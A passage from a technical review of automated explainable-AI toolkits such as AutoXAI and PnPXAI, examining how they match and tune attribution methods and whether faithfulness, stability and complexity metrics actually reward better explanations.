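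The approach can also tune methods that depend on the model's internals. *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for LRP settings that score well on faithfulness, stability or brevity. Its faithfulness score takes the absolute value of a correlation, so reversing the sign of every attribution wouldn't change the score. A user who needs to know whether a feature counted for or against a prediction should check the signs separately.

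### Learning what the user wants

Few users can say whether brevity deserves a weight of 0.45 or 0.5, but they can usually say which of two explanations they prefer. Amare's *AlignXAI* therefore learns to rank explanations from a user's choices between pairs. It first produces 18 explanations of a prediction with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a causal version of SHAP, then discards any explanation if another is better on at least one property and no worse on the rest.

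Amare, of the University of Tartu, compared AlignXAI with AutoXAI on three datasets and four types of model. The test measured how closely each system's ranking matched the user's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 none. With all the quality scores included, AlignXAI scored between 0.45 and 0.96, and AutoXAI between 0 and 0.61. AlignXAI was ahead in all 36 comparisons. With only faithfulness, stability and brevity included, its lead nearly disappeared for two of the models on the bank marketing data.

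The test used simulated users whose preferences were weighted sums of quality scores plus random noise. AutoXAI could have represented those preferences well if given the right weights, so the result supports learning the weights over fixing them in advance. It doesn't show that real people judge explanations this way. Most of the improvement came within 10 to 20 choices per training record, so a real user might have to make many more in total.

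*PREF-XAI* (2026) takes a similar approach to rule-based explanations. The user ranks a few candidate rules, and the system learns a scoring function and can use it to find other rules the user might like.

In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue that explanation tools fail many users because the first step requires them to turn a vague doubt into a question the tool can use. They propose a group of language-model agents that would take a question in the user's own words and choose a suitable method. Bob could then ask "Would this patient be at lower risk if she lost weight?", and the agents should recognise that he needs a counterfactual. AutoXAI's fixed list of questions is less flexible, but the same answers always produce the same shortlist.

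*iSee* (2024) recommends explanation strategies from past cases. A designer describes the AI system and its intended users, and the platform retrieves the strategies that worked in the most similar earlier projects. It can adapt them and later store the new project as another case. This approach can draw on what satisfied real users, which AutoXAI's scores don't measure, but it works badly if nobody has stored a similar case.

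### Explanation services in the cloud

AutoXAI runs on one person's computer. An organisation that tests many models may want a shared service that runs explanations and keeps records of them. Wang and Liu (2024) built one in *Cloud-based XAI Services for Assessing Open Repository Models Under Adversarial Attacks*. It uses separate microservices, which are small programs that communicate over a network, to handle the data, the models, the explanation methods and the scoring. A coordination centre runs the microservices in order.

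Tests with the service covered 90 combinations of six image models, five explanation methods and three types of altered image, plus 18 combinations for tabular data. The service automates running and scoring, but users choose the models, methods and settings, so Alice would still have had to decide which experiments to run.

*An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2024) extended the idea to commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. For each job, users list the data, the microservices and their settings in a task sheet. The coordination centre stores the sheet with the results, so someone can later repeat the job or find out why two explanations differ.

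These companies don't reveal the inside of their classifiers, which rules out methods like Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues therefore used a stand-in:

1. They ran Grad-CAM or a related method on ResNet, an open image classifier, to get a heatmap.
2. They used the heatmap to mask the less important parts of the image.
3. They sent the original and the masked image to the commercial classifier.
4. They measured the relative change in its confidence. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, is a change of 33%.

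A small change in confidence suggests that the highlighted region is enough for the commercial classifier too. LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, caused the smallest changes. With EigenCAM, another related method, confidence changed by more than half for 64.7% of the images.

The heatmap still explains ResNet. The commercial classifier might recognise a dog from its ears while ResNet uses its whole face, and a mask that keeps the face would preserve both models' predictions. The score also has no penalty for large regions, so a heatmap that highlights the entire image would get a perfect score because the mask would leave the image unchanged. A user who can make more requests could run feature ablation or LIME directly on the commercial classifier, because these methods need only its outputs. With 196 image patches, feature ablation would take 197 requests per image, including one for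 the original, while the stand-in method takes two.

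## How PnPXAI matches methods to a neural network and tunes them

Unlike AutoXAI, PnPXAI reads a network's structure to find which explanation methods can run on it. It then tunes those methods' settings. In principle, it could therefore offer Alice gradient methods and LRP as well as LIME and KernelSHAP.

### Three complaints about other toolkits

Kim and colleagues justify building another toolkit with three complaints about the existing ones:

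- Hard-coded implementations tie a toolkit to certain models and data. They aim this at OpenXAI and at XAITK-Saliency, a toolkit that makes heatmaps for image models.
- Some attribution methods need operations on particular layers, which restricts the methods a toolkit can offer. This is about OpenXAI, XAITK-Saliency and AutoXAI.
- Toolkits that don't score or tune explanations recommend worse ones than they could. This is about Captum and OmniXAI.

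The complaint about hard-coding is accurate for OpenXAI, but OpenXAI is a benchmark, and its results are comparable because its models and datasets are fixed. PnPXAI also covers fewer frameworks than OmniXAI. Its package page, by Kim and colleagues, describes automatic detection only for PyTorch models, while OmniXAI also accepts TensorFlow and scikit-learn models.

OpenXAI and AutoXAI do have few methods, as the complaint about layers suggests, but AutoXAI's restriction is also what lets it explain tree models.

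The complaint about scoring is only half right for Captum, which measures infidelity and maximum sensitivity but has no tuning. It fits OmniXAI better, since OmniXAI leaves both scoring and tuning to the user. Neither toolkit recommends methods, so it's a little odd to criticise them for poor recommendations.

AutoXAI already scores and tunes, and Captum already has many methods that use a network's internals. PnPXAI's contribution is to put the two together.

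### Reading the network

PnPXAI's detector uses PyTorch's list of the layers registered in the model, along with symbolic tracing, according to OpenXAIProject's *Detector*. PyTorch's *torch.fx* explains that the tracer feeds fake values, called proxies, through the model's code and records every operation on them. In PyTorch's example, a model adds a parameter to its input, applies a linear layer and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The trace contains all three steps, although only the linear layer is a module. Tracing can therefore find additions and function calls that hooks miss.

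A proxy has no numerical value, so if a network uses one set of layers for bright images and another for dark ones, the tracer can't tell which branch to follow. torch.fx normally stops with an error in such cases. OpenXAIProject warns that detection doesn't cover functions from outside PyTorch or branches like these, and asks users to rewrite models that contain them. A standard ResNet or Alice's small diabetes network should work unchanged, but a research model may need some editing first.

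PnPXAI also changes the model before it runs LRP. The code in OpenXAIProject's LRP documentation replaces each addition with a module, as Zennit's canonizer for ResNets does, so users don't have to know about the doubling problem.

PnPXAI lists LIME and KernelSHAP as suitable for decision trees, but its automatic mode expects a PyTorch model. According to the code in OpenXAIProject's *Auto Explanation*, this mode also checks the model's first parameter to find which processor the model is on. If Alice wrapped a random forest in a PyTorch module, the module would have no parameters and this step would fail. She could add a dummy parameter, but AutoXAI would probably be easier.

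### The matching table

After inspecting the model, PnPXAI looks up suitable methods in a fixed table. These are the entries in OpenXAIProject's *Recommender*, grouped by what they support:

| Methods | Data | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | images, text, tables, time series | all, including decision trees |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, integrated gradients, LRP, RAP | images, text, time series | linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
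| FullGrad | images | linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | images, time series | convolutional |
| Attention rollout, transformer attribution | images, text | transformer |

Several of these are variations on methods described earlier. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the input, while SmoothGrad takes their average. RAP is related to LRP. FullGrad adds the contributions of the network's bias terms to those of its inputs. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive transformer layers, and transformer attribution also uses relevance and gradients.

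Convolutional image classifiers and vision transformers each get 12 methods from this table. Text transformers get 11, and recurrent models for text or time series get nine. Any model for tabular data gets two.

For a convolutional model that takes both images and text, the table in the paper appears to allow ten methods, but Kim and colleagues list nine. The current documentation matches their list, because a method must support both data types to qualify and FullGrad now supports only images. The paper's table therefore probably overstated the range of data types FullGrad supports.

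The entry for tabular data is harder to defend. PnPXAI's current table still excludes LRP and integrated gradients, the two methods that Kim and colleagues used on their kidney-injury records. Both methods can mathematically be applied to tabular data, and OpenXAI runs four gradient methods on it. Gradients mean little for a categorical column such as marital status, which is a practical reason for caution, but a rule that excluded only categorical columns would address that.

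This matters to Alice because gradient methods would suit her network, which is differentiable and takes ten mostly continuous measurements. PnPXAI would inspect the network but still recommend LIME and KernelSHAP, the same two methods AutoXAI would offer without inspecting it. She could choose integrated gradients in PnPXAI's manual mode, but then she would be doing the matching herself.

The table also conflicts with the documentation of individual methods. It allows integrated gradients on recurrent networks, but OpenXAIProject's *IntegratedGradients* lists only linear, convolutional and attention layers. OpenXAIProject's *Gradient* does list two kinds of recurrent layer for the plain gradient. Integrated gradients is an average of plain gradients, so it's hard to see why it shouldn't work on recurrent layers if the plain gradient does.

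Matching by layer type can also go wrong when a layer is used in an unusual way. Many vision transformers use one convolution at the start to cut the image into patches. Software that only checked for a convolution would recommend Grad-CAM for such a model, even though nearly all the processing happens in attention layers. Users with a hybrid architecture should check the list of recommended methods before tuning any of them.

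### What runs underneath

PnPXAI's integrated gradients code calls Captum, and its plain gradient and LRP code uses Zennit. As with OpenXAI, a match between its integrated gradients results and Captum's is therefore not independent confirmation.

By default, PnPXAI runs integrated gradients with 20 steps and a baseline of zeros. Twenty is the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found usually sufficient, so users who skip the tuning should at least check that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

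LRP comes in four variants. `LRPUniformEpsilon` applies the epsilon rule throughout and accepts linear, convolutional, recurrent and attention layers. The other three use different combinations of rules, and the documentation lists only convolution for them. The LRP row in the matching table therefore covers four methods for a convolutional network but only one for a transformer.

The variants also start from different values of epsilon, 0.25 for `LRPUniformEpsilon` and 0.000001 for the others. An epsilon of 0.25 keeps about 98% of the relevance for a neuron with an output of 10, but only 29% for a neuron with an output of 0.1. A large epsilon therefore suppresses neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, which can make a heatmap look cleaner.

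PnPXAI can tune epsilon, and gamma where a variant uses it, but not the input limits of `LRPEpsilonGammaBox`. This variant assumes that inputs lie between −3 and 3, which suits images with the usual ImageNet scaling, whose values run from about −2.1 to 2.6, but not raw pixels from 0 to 255. Users with raw pixels have to change the limits themselves.

### What ABPC measures

The main score in PnPXAI is the area between perturbation curves, or ABPC. It works like Lee and colleagues' test of dynamicLRP: the software blanks out features in steps, in both orders, and records the probability of the explained class after each step. The code in OpenXAIProject's *Metrics* amounts to

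$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(p_k^{\text{least first}} - p_k^{\text{most first}}\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability at step $k$ and $n$ is 10 by default. The code can also limit how negative each difference gets, but the default limit is −1, which a difference between two probabilities can never go below.

Here is an invented example with an image of four patches:

| Patches blanked | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Difference |
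|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The ABPC is the average difference, 0.35. Reversing the ranking would give −0.35. Random rankings average zero, because a reversed random order is still random, so users can compare scores with zero. The areas that Lee and colleagues reported for dynamicLRP, such as 1.46, must be on a different scale, since ABPC can't exceed 1.

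The two halves of the score test different things. DFKI, the German research centre for AI, describes blanking the most relevant features first as a test of whether they are necessary for the prediction. Blanking the least relevant first tests whether the remaining features are sufficient. A heatmap that highlighted only one of two redundant clues could do well on sufficiency and badly on necessity, and the average wouldn't show which result was low.

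ABPC also ignores the sizes of the attributions. The sets (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) get the same score if the features are in the same order, although the first gives one feature nearly all the credit and the second divides it almost evenly. Bob would draw very different conclusions from them, so if he is going to read the numbers as well as the ranking, Alice needs another check, such as completeness or infidelity.

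Kim and colleagues cite a fairness paper, *Retiring ΔDP* (2023), as the source for ABPC, probably because two different measures share the abbreviation. OpenXAIProject's *Evaluator* repeats the citation. In the fairness paper, ABPC is the area between probability density curves, which measures how far a model's scores differ between groups such as men and women. It does not involve blanking out features. DFKI traces the explanation score to two papers from 2020, one by Nguyen and colleagues and one by Schulz and colleagues. The code computes the explanation score, so only the citation is wrong, but it could mislead readers who follow it to find out what the number means.

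### The other default scores

PnPXAI uses ABPC and three other scores by default, except for text, which has its own list. OpenXAIProject groups these four scores under correctness (which this report calls faithfulness), continuity (stability) and compactness. It also names completeness, meaning whether the explanation covers everything relevant, as a property to evaluate, but has no separate score for it.

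MuFidelity is a second measure of faithfulness. It makes 150 altered copies of an image, blanks about a fifth of the squares in a 9 × 9 grid in each, and correlates the fall in the model's output with the total attribution of the blanked squares. It uses a rank correlation, so it's also insensitive to the scale of the attributions. Before blanking the squares, the code adds noise to the image but trims the noise so that it can only lower pixel values, which looks unintentional.

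PnPXAI's sensitivity metric is essentially Captum's maximum sensitivity, estimated from eight copies of the input with random noise of up to 0.2 added to every value. OpenXAI's tests change the input by only about 0.00001, so stability scores from the two toolkits aren't comparable.

Complexity has a more serious problem. The usual version, from the 2020 paper by Bhatt, Weller and Moura that the documentation cites, turns the attributions into shares of the total and computes their entropy. Entropy is low when a few features have most of the credit. PnPXAI's code instead sorts the attribution values into ten bins and computes the entropy of the bin counts. The two versions can rank explanations in opposite orders, as this example with ten features shows:

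| Explanation | Entropy of the shares | Entropy of the bins |
|---|---|---|
| One feature gets all the credit | 0 | 0.33 |
| All ten get equal credit | 2.30 | 0 |

A lower score is meant to indicate a simpler explanation. The code gives the lowest possible score to an explanation that credits every feature equally, because all the values then fall into a single bin. This score wouldn't help Alice find the short explanation Bob wants.

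It wouldn't run on her data anyway, because the code rejects attributions that don't have three or four dimensions, and a table of patients and measurements has two. MuFidelity's grid also requires an image. That leaves her with at most ABPC and sensitivity.

### Tuning, and what the user still decides

Kim and colleagues describe the tuning as a grid search, which tries every combination of a set of values. The current software also offers random search and the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which is the default. TPE divides the settings it has tried into good and bad ones, then proposes new settings that resemble the good ones more than the bad. It suits continuous settings such as epsilon, which the software searches on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 1. Unlike a full grid search, TPE can give different answers on different runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

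OpenXAIProject's *Optimizer* shows that each trial, run through the Optuna library, changes the explanation method's settings and a postprocessor, which may normalise or otherwise transform the attributions. For integrated gradients, the settings include the baseline, which AutoXAI's published searches did not vary. They also seem to include the number of steps, from 10 to 90 in increments of 10, although the documentation calls this a noise level.

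Tuning the baseline and the number of steps is questionable. Changing the baseline changes the question that the explanation answers, as the product example showed. If the search selects an average patient as the baseline instead of a healthy one because the score is higher, Bob gets a comparison he may not have wanted. More steps, by contrast, bring the sum closer to the true integral, but a search could still select 10 steps if the less accurate result scored higher. Alice would do better to agree on a fixed baseline with Bob and set the number of steps high enough for the attributions to add up.

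The postprocessor needs checking as well. Multiplying all attributions by the same positive factor doesn't affect ABPC, but taking absolute values can change the ranking and removes the signs. If Bob needs signs, Alice should check which postprocessor the tuner selected. Quantus' *User guidelines* list signed versus unsigned attributions, normalisation and the method of altering the input among the choices that usually affect scores significantly. They also suggest scoring a random explanation as a control.

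Each call tunes one method using one score. The example on the package page uses 16 images and 50 trials. With ABPC's ten steps in each direction, that takes about 16,000 predictions (50 × 16 × 20), plus the computation for the explanations. Tuning nine methods this way would take about 144,000 predictions. MuFidelity uses 150 copies of each image, so tuning a single method with it would take about 120,000.

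Unlike AutoXAI, PnPXAI does not combine weighted scores for faithfulness, stability and brevity during a tuning run, though it has a function for ranking methods across several scores afterwards. This avoids the arbitrary weights that decided AutoXAI's winner, but stability does not affect a search for faithfulness.

The user also has to specify whether a higher or lower score is better. The default is to maximise the score, which is right for ABPC and MuFidelity but wrong for sensitivity and complexity, where lower is better. Someone who tuned for stability without changing the default would be searching for the least stable settings. Kim and colleagues' own example is confusing because the line that maximises the score has a comment reading "less is better".

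The user chooses which records to tune on, and can choose just one. Alice could tune on Bob's rare cases alone, whereas AutoXAI tunes on the whole dataset. But if she tunes separately for each patient, two patients may get different baselines, and Bob shouldn't then compare their attributions.

KAIST's announcement describes PnPXAI as usable without expert knowledge. That seems fair for producing a first set of heatmaps from a standard image model, because the user writes short functions that specify where to find the inputs and labels, and the software does the rest. Tuning still requires knowing what the scores mean.

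### Three cases and a survey

Kim and colleagues demonstrate PnPXAI on models for liver tumours, kidney injury and bank fraud. These cases show that the toolkit can be useful outside standard image benchmarks, on problems where people have good reasons to want an explanation. They are much weaker evidence that the automatic matching and tuning work. The kidney case used two methods that the matching table wouldn't have recommended, so someone must have chosen them using their own judgement. A plausible explanation of a tumour or a fraudulent application doesn't establish that the tuned settings were better than the defaults.

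In a survey of 31 people, average satisfaction ranged from 3.94 to 4.13 out of 5, depending on the question. The best-rated aspect received only about six more points in total than the worst, so I would conclude that people were generally satisfied and ignore the differences between questions.

The survey didn't compare PnPXAI with another tool, so people might have given Captum or OmniXAI a 4 as well, or been just as pleased with PnPXAI's default settings. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of understanding, because a clear-looking heatmap can please people whether or not it is faithful to the model. A more informative test would give one group tuned explanations and another group default ones, and measure which group better predicted the model's output on new cases.

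### Later releases and uses

The Python Package Index lists PnPXAI at version 0.1.4, an early version number, so the interface may still change. Descriptions in the paper can already be out of date, as with the move from grid search to TPE. OpenXAIProject's separate *pnpxai experiments* repository has instructions for rerunning experiments, including one using ImageNet. It specifies a fixed software environment, which should make the results easier to reproduce than those of most research code.

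The package page also lists two medical uses with other Korean universities, one for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and one for dysarthria, a speech disorder. The Alzheimer's project used a counterfactual method called LEAR. The matching table contains no counterfactual methods, so this use is evidence of interest in the wider project but not of successful automatic matching.

### Rival pipelines

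Other developers have automated different parts of the job. According to its *Reference index*, the library xai-agg runs several methods and combines them into one explanation instead of choosing a single method. It bases the combination on scores for complexity, sensitivity and faithfulness. By default, it weighs these scores with a decision procedure called TOPSIS, which measures how close each method comes to an imaginary ideal with the best result on every score.

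Combining methods can average out sampling noise, which would help with LIME and KernelSHAP, but it is risky when the methods measure different things. In the earlier logistic regression example, the rates of change were (2, 1) and the contributions were (0.2, 3), so the two explanations ranked the features in opposite orders. Averaging the ranks gives a tie, which misrepresents both explanations. Alice should combine only methods that answer the same question with the same baseline.

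DataSystemsGroupUT's *AutoXAI* is another project with that name. It recommends global explanation methods, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole table of data rather than for one patient. Its developers call it a research prototype, and its repository had only four commits, so it is far from a finished rival to PnPXAI.

Language-model agents can now run this kind of software too. *Get xai methodology*, a page in Glama's directory of agent tools, describes a tool on a server called xai-mcp. An agent is supposed to call the tool before explaining a model, and the tool returns instructions on which tools to use, in what order, and which mistakes to avoid. These instructions serve some of the same purpose as PnPXAI's matching table, but an agent can also consider what the user asked. For example, it might detect that Bob wants to know what would lower a patient's predicted risk, a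 question no attribution method answers directly.

The directory's five-out-of-five rating for the tool's usage guidelines measures how clearly the description tells an agent when to use the tool, not how good the explanations are. An agent could also choose differently when asked the same question twice, while PnPXAI's table always gives the same list for the same model and data type. A medical laboratory might sensibly let an agent suggest the method, then save the chosen method, baseline and settings so that Alice can rerun the explanation without the agent.

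## Whether a higher score means a better explanation

AutoXAI and PnPXAI are both based on the assumption that the settings with the highest score give the best explanation. Several groups have tested this assumption by scoring damaged explanations, comparing different scores with one another, and comparing scores with what people can do with an explanation.

### The case for tuning

Alice has to use some settings, and the defaults are often arbitrary. Moving the baseline changed the attribution for the product example from (3, 3) to (0, 6). For GPT-2, Captum's default for single tokens replaces each one with an exclamation mark. Developers chose these defaults without seeing her data. Cugny and colleagues note that published comparisons of methods also use settings that nobody tuned for the properties she needs.

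Other people can also check a reported score. A colleague can only agree or disagree if Alice says that a heatmap looks right, but if she reports a score along with the baseline, the noise and the patients she used, the colleague can rerun the test and may get a different result.

There is some evidence that improving one score can improve another. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced both of Captum's scores, infidelity and sensitivity, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). When they averaged explanations over nearby inputs to make them more stable, infidelity also improved in most cases.

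It's less clear how much a hyperparameter search improves on sensible settings chosen by hand. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) set each method's hyperparameters for the LATEC benchmark by looking at the results. When they tried other reasonable settings for the top five methods, the rankings hardly changed.

### A perfect score for a useless explanation

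Suppose some software gives every patient the same attribution: 1 for body mass index and 0 for the other nine measurements. It never runs the model. Its maximum sensitivity is

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\frac{\|a(y)-a(x)\|}{\|a(x)\|} = \frac{0}{1} = 0$$

which is the best possible score. (The attribution can't be all zeros, because Captum's version of the formula would then divide by zero.) Yeh and colleagues knew about this and called the optimum "a vacuous constant explanation".

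A constant attribution can also be correct. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input and gives the exact rates of change. Its maximum sensitivity is also 0, so it gets the same score as the useless constant attribution.

Adding a faithfulness score can distinguish the true gradient from a made-up constant explanation. For the earlier investment model, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, the true gradient (1.05, 10) has an infidelity of 0 for any change to the inputs. The made-up constant (1, 0) predicts a fall of 1 when both inputs fall by 1. The actual fall is 11.05, so the squared error is about 101.

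But a poor explanation can also get a good combined score. Suppose the software shrinks its attribution to 0.001 for body mass index and 0 for everything else. The explanation is still perfectly stable, and because it uses only one feature, it gets the best possible brevity score. If the noise barely changes the model's output, its infidelity will also be very low, as it would be for an all-zero attribution on Captum's film reviews. In a weighted sum, perfect stability and brevity could outweigh any lack of faithfulness, and a small change in the weights was enough to change AutoXAI's winner.

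LIME and KernelSHAP wouldn't produce this exact attribution, but a search can move towards it. Averaging an explanation over a wider neighbourhood makes it more similar across patients, so a search that rewarded only stability would choose the widest neighbourhood available. Yeh and colleagues improved both scores only because they limited the smoothing.

### What infidelity rewards

Yeh and colleagues also worked out which explanation gets the best possible infidelity, and the answer depends on how the test changes the input:

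| Change to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Plain gradient |
| One feature at a time goes to zero | The effect of removing each feature, as in occlusion |
| Groups of features go to zero, with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |

(In the last two rows, the optimal attribution has to be multiplied by the input to give the explanation named.)

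Tuning several methods against infidelity with small noise therefore mostly measures how close each one comes to the plain gradient. OpenXAI's known answer favoured gradients for a similar reason. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues more generally that some faithfulness metrics work so much like the explanation methods they evaluate that they mainly measure that similarity.

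### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is faulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output with the same baseline and the same way of altering the input. A plain gradient and a KernelSHAP attribution measure different things, so there is little reason to expect them to match. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in for absent features and how it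 handles effects that several features produce together. Correlated features can cause disagreement even in a model without such joint effects.

This makes it harder to interpret the output of a pipeline that tunes each method separately. If PnPXAI's search selects one baseline for integrated gradients and another for KernelSHAP, the two explanations may differ only because their baselines do. This is another reason to fix the baseline first.

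*XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models), KernelSHAP and LIME. It concluded that agreement among them makes a result less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but does not prove that the relationship is correct. I would discount agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, because both estimate Shapley values.

### How often metrics disagree

LATEC is still the largest test of whether metrics agree. Klein and colleagues applied 17 explanation methods to images, 3D scans and point clouds, and scored the results with 20 metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, which gave 7,560 combinations. For each explanation method, they tested whether the metrics' rankings varied significantly less than random rankings would.

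For images, the metrics mostly agreed about KernelSHAP and two related methods. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), the metrics passed the test in only about 27% of cases. The test could have missed some agreement, so failing it doesn't mean the rankings were random. But for these four methods, a researcher using only one or two metrics could easily get a different result by choosing others.

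Metrics can also all be misleading even when they agree. The three complexity metrics agreed almost entirely, and they ranked Grad-CAM's smooth blobs as more complex than maps of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues found this implausible and suspect it happens because all three metrics treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the highlighted pixels are adjacent.

A more recent benchmark had more favourable results for some of the metrics. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Five faithfulness metrics, including ABPC, PnPXAI's main score, ranked the methods in similar orders. Two others were not useful, because monotonicity, which can only be 0 or 1, was nearly always 0, and infidelity with random noise, the form AutoXAI uses, gave almost the same score to every method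 that didn't rely on attention weights.

The five agree partly because they all replace features with the same values. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, but it had an advantage because it also replaces features with those values.

Metrics that replace features can still contradict each other, as the two halves of ABPC can. Suppose a model's output is $0.5\max(A,B) + 0.4P$, where $A$ and $B$ are two blood tests that detect the same thing and $P$ is blood pressure. All three are 1, so the output is 0.9. One explanation names only $A$ as important and another names only $P$:

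| Feature named | Fall in output if only this feature remains (lower is better) | Fall in output if this feature is removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| $P$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first measure, sufficiency, ranks $A$ higher, while the second, comprehensiveness, ranks $P$ higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank explanations in the opposite order to the other two. It argues that this happens because each metric tests a different claim about the model, not because of measurement error. An attribution doesn't come with a statement of which claim is intended, so the right metric depends on what the explanation is for.

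US credit law, for example, requires a lender that refuses a loan to state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Official guidance describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the other with all applicants. These two baselines could give different reasons. Even a detailed legal rule therefore leaves the choice of baseline partly open, and there would be no legal justification for letting a search pick whichever one scored higher.

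### Inputs the model never saw

Most faithfulness tests blank out features and measure how the output changes. An image with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost evidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this as a fundamental weakness of such tests.

To measure how much the choice of replacement value matters, Saifullah and colleagues randomly replaced 10% to 80% of the features in test documents and recorded how much the model's accuracy fell. The fall depended on the replacement value, and the differences grew as they replaced more features. For images, an average image lowered accuracy less than a random one, and for text, a special mask token lowered it less than the alternatives. For each type of data, they chose the replacement that lowered accuracy least,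 reasoning that all of them remove information and any extra loss probably comes from the altered inputs being unusual.

That rule is reasonable, but a replacement can also do little damage because it leaves the evidence in place. *Back to the Baseline* describes a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the background realistically, it will paint more snow, and the test will make the background look unimportant. This is a risk for newer tests such as the one in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses an image generator to fill the gaps.

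An older remedy, ROAR, also removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on this test. But the new model isn't the one Alice wants to explain, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) warns that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways.

Tabular data has the same problem when features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested explanations by turning them into predictors. They read each feature's effect from a curve, added up the effects and used $R^2$ to measure how well the sum reproduced the model's output on new data. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the sum does no better than always guessing the average output.

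Partial dependence plots create unlikely records when features are correlated, because they change one feature at a time. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85, the curves reproduced two tree-based models well ($R^2$ of about 0.9) but a neural network poorly (0.54). Rescaling each curve by a single number largely fixed this. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it directly, that neural networks return inflated or deflated values for records unlike the training data, while tree models' predictions can't be distorted as much. If they are right, Alice has particular reason to worry about these plots, because her model is a neural network and blood measurements are often correlated.

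### Testing the metrics with bad explanations

A metric should at least prefer a good explanation to a damaged copy of it. Selbæk and Hammer checked this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model. They added increasing amounts of noise to each explanation's curves. They also made a permuted version, which keeps the same attribution values but assigns them to the wrong feature values, so that the effect of a high body mass index might end up on a low one. These are the shares of cases in which each metric preferred the undamaged explanation:

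| Metric | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Permuted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 99.8% | 98% |
| $R^2$ of the rebuilt predictions | 93% | 98% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The average includes a medium level of noise. Guessing would score 50%. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions of random groups of features with the effect of removing them, did very well. Infidelity usually gave the permuted explanation the better score, probably because its test depends largely on the size of the attributions, which permuting doesn't change.

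Sparseness and complexity metrics usually scored the damaged version better, because noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. This isn't exactly a failure, since neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness. But in a weighted sum, giving these metrics more weight to favor short explanations can also favor noisy ones.

Maximum sensitivity did well here even though it gives a constant attribution the best possible score. The damage made the explanations jagged, which this metric detects, and the test didn't include a constant attribution. So passing a test like this shows only that a metric detects the kinds of damage the test includes.

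*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) reports a worse result for the same score. The score was correctly 0 for the exact explanations of a decision tree, but it didn't identify purely random explanations as unstable. Because the score has no upper limit, it's harder to say what a random explanation should get than what a perfect one should.

Earlier work had found similar problems. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested 14 metrics and used three dummy methods, such as random heatmaps, to show the limits of the metrics' rankings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap that beat leading methods on existing metrics.

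### Combining explanations

If no method is clearly best, one option is to combine several. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, used Captum to produce 12 explanations for each of a set of photographs and compared several ways of merging them:

| Explanation | Faithfulness error (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Highlights the marked object (higher is better) |
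|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single method | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.72 |
| Simple average after rescaling | 0.023 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.79 |
| Average weighted by quality scores | 0.024 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 0.76 |
| Model trained on human markings | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.81 |

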